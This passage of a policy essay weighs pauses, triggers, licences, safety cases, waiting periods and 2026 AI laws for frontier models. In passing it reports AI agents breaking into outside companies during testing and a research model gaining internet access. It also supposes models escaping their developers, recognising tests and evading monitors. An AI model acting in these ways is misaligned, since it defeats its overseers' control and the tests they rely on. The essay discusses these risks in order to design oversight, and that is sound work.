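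It is less clear when to pause. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then waiting for months or a few years before using it widely. During that time, researchers could study the actual system and might make it safer much faster than by studying weaker ones.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a pause during a period of very rapid AI progress helps if it begins early. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start raises the chance of survival by about 12% in relative terms. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and a pause that begins after about sixteen months does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous by then and little later danger remains for new research to prevent. An early pause is more valuable if developers use the time to move computing power into safety research.

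The disagreement is mainly about how much more productive safety research becomes as AI systems improve. If its productivity rises as sharply as Bostrom expects, a later pause can be better in the second model too. Nobody has good evidence on this yet. A late pause also requires developers to recognise a dangerous system while they can still stop it, and OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face.

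### Dangers that caution could create

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire, but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. One is that careful developers could lose their lead to careless ones. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six months, its rival will be ahead for the last three. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company or country, because Bostrom thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart.

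The objection that caution would let rivals win the AI race is weak when the precautions take a few weeks or rivals adopt them too. It also assumes that winning makes a country safer. A country may deter its enemies by getting a powerful weapon first, but it gains nothing by being first to build an AI system it can't control.

Restrictions might also concentrate power. If a licence cost $50 million, a start-up with $20 million couldn't afford one, but a company that spends billions on AI would hardly notice the expense. A government might exempt its armed forces from a pause, which Bostrom warns would encourage destructive uses, reduce public oversight and perhaps make a coup easier. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require surveillance that a future government might abuse.

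These are good reasons to oppose broad licences and secret military exemptions. They are weaker against rules for the largest models, because few companies can afford to build those anyway. Unrestricted competition could also concentrate power if one company or state got far ahead.

Delay would also postpone tools against other catastrophes, such as faster vaccines against an engineered plague. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about a 3.5% chance of existential catastrophe in a century, or 0.035% a year. Even if superintelligence would remove all these dangers at once, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI, which Ord puts at 10%, by more than 0.035 percentage points. The superforecasters gave much lower figures for every danger, but the comparison gives about the same result.

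All these estimates are guesses, and the yearly danger could rise if existing AI systems made biological weapons easier to build. Even so, this is a weak objection to a short delay that gives safety researchers time to make progress, and a much stronger one to a permanent ban. If the other dangers stayed at 3.5% a century, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 30%.

Progress might also be more abrupt after a pause. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year through a two-year pause in training, developers would have about eleven times as much computing power by the end. They might then build much stronger models before anyone had learned from intermediate ones. This danger is manageable because developers would probably buy fewer chips during a pause and a government could lift the limits in stages.

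A temporary pause could also become permanent, though this is less likely if it starts with a review date, as the biologists' pause of 1974 did.

### Limiting only the most capable systems

Many of AI's current benefits don't depend on the most powerful models. Insilico had begun testing rentosertib in people before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a system that reads scans doesn't need to be able to write software or plan experiments. A limit on training more capable general models would not affect these uses. Companies and hospitals are also still learning to use the models they have, so the benefits could keep growing for years.

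The main loss would be discoveries that need more capable AI, perhaps including the large gains in life expectancy that Jones and Bostrom consider. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. A government therefore can't expect to avoid all the danger while keeping all the benefits.

Caution about AI can sometimes change who gets access first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a policy of giving defenders access to open-weight models before the public release. Each year of delay brings a loss, and harm can build up before the release as well as after it, so a longer wait isn't always better.

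The losses from caution varied just as widely in the other fields. Biologists gave up little in 1974, while Germany's reactor closures caused many deaths. Cutting emissions is expensive, but countries can spread the cost over decades.

Delaying the most capable AI models by a few months would probably be closer to the biologists' pause, so Gardiner's condition could reasonably hold. Banning all AI would be more like closing the reactors, since people would lose tools they already use. A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether superintelligence would give people much longer lives.

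## Which rules would these differences justify?

The features that set AI apart favour different rules, and there are many options between a delay of a few months and a permanent ban. AI's speed favours rules that take effect without a new debate. Its generality favours duties on the model itself as well as on how it is used, and the possibility of losing control favours checks that begin during training.

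### Matching the rule to the danger

A legislature that takes three years to pass a law can't respond to a danger that develops in three months, but it can decide in advance what must happen when a particular warning sign appears. This arrangement is often called a trigger. For example, if a model escapes from its developer's computers, the law could require the developer to stop every copy and not restart until an outside investigator has found the cause.

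A trigger is unreliable if the company that would have to stop also decides whether the condition has been met. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, "critical" being the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had since dismantled the team that makes these assessments.

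Officials also need a practical way to stop a model. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggests using the specialised chips that the largest models need. Each chip would perform a fixed amount of computation and then require new permission to continue, so a government could switch off a model by withholding that permission. Manufacturers would have to build this control into the chips before an emergency, and whoever controlled the permissions would need close supervision.

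Because AI has so many uses and nobody can recall published weights, some duties have to fall on the developer. The developer can test models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents, while the existing regulators of hospitals, banks and power grids continue to oversee how AI is used in those sectors.

A check just before release comes too late to stop an agent that breaks out during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes that the law require companies to assess the risks each time they start training one of the most capable models or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training, internal use or release if the danger to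 the public was unacceptable.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports these powers on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects disputes over any decision to block a model, because risk assessment is too immature a science to settle them, but he would rather have the government decide than the companies.

### What would the main proposals require?

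The most restrictive proposal is a ban on superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for one that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The campaigner Andrea Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act before another warning incident occurs. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that bills in the United States and Britain would impose such a ban.

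Such a ban would still allow today's tools, but defining what it forbids is hard. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so a company could break the law without knowing. Aguirre wants clear definitions of anything governments prohibit. In practice, that probably means limiting something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, though such a limit might also block some harmless models.

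David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*) reports that he wants AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning used at nuclear power plants. Robinson wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. In three and a half years there, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

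Published accounts of Robinson's essay mention no licence, though his argument is often compared to reactor licensing. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he thinks the debate has to go beyond particular laws to the culture inside companies, and that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside them. A licence could supply such an incentive. It would work better for things an inspector can check, such as security, staffing and how quickly a company can stop its systems, than for a model's hidden goals, because nobody has a list of parts to inspect for those goals like the list of pipes and pumps a reactor engineer has.

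Companies in an industry can also press one another to operate safely. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that each AI company's future depends on how the others behave, and that they could learn from nuclear operators. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because a disaster at one could have led the government to close them all. But those utilities mostly served separate regions, while AI companies compete for the same customers, and a company that expects to beat its rivals has less reason to let them inspect it.

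Safety cases are more flexible than a general licence. A developer might first argue that a model can't do serious damage from a sealed laboratory, then make separate cases for letting employees use it and for releasing it. OpenAI adopted something similar in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now requires a review before a model moves to each new stage. A legal version would need an outside body with the power to reject a developer's argument.

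Requiring disclosure is less burdensome than requiring proof that a model is safe, because a company only has to report its tests and incidents. Disclosure is worth requiring even if the danger is small, since it gives regulators evidence they lack. OpenAI has asked for more than disclosure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wants compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release.

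Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI that somebody has already built. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think it unwise to rely mainly on making models obey or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Resilience could include faster software repairs, screening of synthetic DNA and hospitals that can work without AI. These defences also help against human hackers and natural epidemics, so they are useful even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. They would do much less against a system that could overcome many defences at once.

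| Proposal | What it requires | What would lift the restriction | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody builds it | Scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | Its supporters, that people could control it |
| Licence | Permission to train or run the most capable models | A regulator's approval | The developer, that its model and organisation are safe enough |
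| Safety case | An argument for each stage of use | Acceptance of the case for that stage | The developer, that each claim holds |
| Disclosure | Reports on tests and incidents | Nothing, as it restricts no model | The government, that there is a danger before it restricts anything |
| Resilience | Stronger defences across society | Nothing, as it restricts no model | Nobody, though governments should check that the defences work |

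The evidence about loss of control is strong enough to justify disclosure, outside testing and safety cases for the most capable models, because the burden they impose is small compared with the harm they might prevent. A ban needs a stronger argument about future systems. It becomes easier to defend if developers come close to superintelligence but still can't explain how they would control it.

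### The pauses of 2026

Meanwhile, companies have experimented with slowing down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without a live internet connection, and OpenAI said that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is an improvement on the eight days it took to notice the attack on Hugging Face, but the system still depends on someone giving the order.

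In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's abilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

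The waiting period is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one. Lifland estimated the waiting period's effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
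| Six-week delay in main training | Dangerous abilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI system, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only a little worse. The estimates are very uncertain, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they come from the same model.

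Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The proposed wait falls well short of that. Going from 14 days to 60 more than quadruples the wait but makes the delay only 3.4 times as long. If that pattern continues, a year's delay would need a wait of more than 170 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations are enough to reach the critical stage, as he supposes they might be, the waits would add up to only 84 days. The comparison assumes that the edge is close, but the arithmetic is a fair criticism of a measure that Amodei himself calls a small first step.

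Besides slowing AI development, a waiting period could let testers study a model before it influences its successors and let companies learn how to run a pause. But a fixed wait may end before the testers finish. METR published its review of one Anthropic risk report sixteen weeks after the date the report covered, which is longer than the 90 days Amodei proposes. A better rule would set a minimum wait and extend it until the outside review is complete.

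Voluntary pauses also leave the company in charge of its own limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Anthropic's lead is a good reason for someone else to enforce the slowdown, though not a reason to reject the proposal.

### What the law requires in December 2026

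The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

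Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act does not directly address human extinction. Its main text does not, but the voluntary code that the Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. A bigger weakness is that the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke into outside companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the law is weakest during testing, when the danger of losing control begins.

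In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. This arrangement lacks the main advantage of a proper licence, which is that applicants know what they have to prove. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

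American states have mostly chosen disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers some dangers that arise before release. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Neither state requires permission to train a model. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

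### Does international law already oblige states to act?

Druzin and his co-authors believe that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the danger of extinction, even before anyone has proved that AI could destroy humanity. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty can't excuse a state that fails to act against a grave threat. They combine this with the right to life in human rights law, which requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

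The second step has some support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. A government whose own safety institute had warned it about the danger from AI would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

The first step is weaker. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact legal scope. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The International Court of Justice used precaution to interpret other duties in its 2025 climate opinion, but it could rely on an agreed body of science, and there is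 no such agreement about extinction from AI.

Enforcement would be difficult too. The United States has ratified the civil and political rights treaty but denies that it applies to people outside American territory. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state could not simply take them to that court over AI.

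Even a binding duty to act would leave the choice of rule open. A state could claim to meet the duty by requiring incident reports, while a critic could insist on a ban. States also have a duty to protect people from disease, so a government could cite the medicines that AI might produce as a reason against a ban. The argument shows that uncertainty is a poor legal excuse for doing nothing, but governments would still need a treaty to agree on particular limits.

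### Counting the whole series of models

A treaty or national law would also have to avoid the scope problem, in which a regulator approves many small risks that add up to a large one. Amodei's waiting period is vulnerable to this because it would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so developers could improve their models in steps too small to count. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement.

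A cumulative threshold measures the total change since the last full review. Suppose a law requires a review whenever a model uses at least four times as much computing power in training as its predecessor, and a company doubles the amount with each release. After six more releases, its newest model has used 64 times as much as the original without any review. If the law instead compares each model with the last one that passed a review, the second, fourth and sixth of those releases need one.

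Regulators could also cap the total risk from all developers. Climate scientists use a similar idea when they calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming exceeds a given level.

Nobody can measure a model's risk as accurately as carbon dioxide emissions, so a limit written in probabilities would give a false impression of precision. Computing power is easier to measure. The AI Futures Project would rather cap how much of it companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A cap doesn't require officials to judge whether each model is safe. But as methods improve, the same computing power produces more capable models, so officials would have to tighten the cap or also test what the models can do.

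### How could a rule be relaxed?

Lawmakers should loosen precautionary rules if the danger turns out to be small, as happened with the rules on recombinant DNA after Asilomar. This is easier if they say at the start what evidence would persuade them. "Broad scientific consensus" is a poor test unless somebody decides who counts as a scientist and how many dissenters are too many. It is also hard to meet, because researchers can't study a superintelligent system directly while the law forbids anyone to build one.

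Passing behavioural tests should not be enough to lift a limit if models can recognise the tests. Better evidence would include a model failing to evade its monitors even after outside experts trained it to try, or new methods reliably detecting goals that researchers had hidden in a model. Regulators could then relax the limit in stages, starting inside a sealed laboratory, and watch for problems at each stage.

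A waiting period can produce some of this evidence. Suppose testers find 20 serious faults in a series of models during 90-day waits, 19 of them in the first 45 days. Regulators would have a reason to consider a shorter wait, provided that missing the other one would have been tolerable. If serious faults kept appearing in the final week, regulators should extend the wait.

The law must also say what happens if the regulator does nothing. In the United States, a 1976 law generally let a company start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not objected within 90 days. Since 2016, the agency has had to decide on the chemical's safety before production can start. An overworked agency let dangerous products through under the old rule and can hold up harmless ones under the new one. For minor AI models, automatic approval after a deadline is reasonable. For a model that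 might escape its developer's control, the restriction should continue until the review is complete, and the government should pay for enough reviewers to prevent long delays.

Rules also need an expiry or renewal date. A ban that lasts forever by default gives its supporters little reason to look for evidence against it, but if it expires automatically, companies may just wait for it to end. Lawmakers could let small restrictions expire but require a public vote, based on an independent report, before lifting a restriction on the most dangerous systems.

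### What if only some countries adopt the rules?

Some rules help a country even if no other country adopts them. Patching software faster protects its hospitals from attackers anywhere, and stronger security makes its companies' models harder to steal. Rules in large markets can also influence foreign developers, because a company that wants European customers has to comply with European law.

A limit on development is different because, as Aguirre points out, a company can escape a local ban by moving, and a rival abroad can continue its work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for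 the slowdown itself to begin.

How much a country can slow down on its own depends on its lead. Lifland thinks making the danger very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race.

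Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks that careful companies can build it safely, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If a few months of extra safety work would be enough, a country with a modest lead could do the work alone. If it would take several years, national rules can at most prepare for an international agreement. Nobody knows how long the work will take, which is a reason to start negotiating that agreement now.

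An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. A small number of manufacturers make the chips used in large data centres, so inspectors could begin by counting the chips and checking how companies use them. These inspections would be less effective against a secret project using chips that a country had stockpiled, or against methods that needed much less computing power.

Diplomats have not yet agreed on a shared limit on AI development or a power to halt it. After world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed their words but asked for practical measures. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and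 beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Without a shared limit or a power to halt development, two governments could both honour such a compact while their companies kept racing to develop AI.
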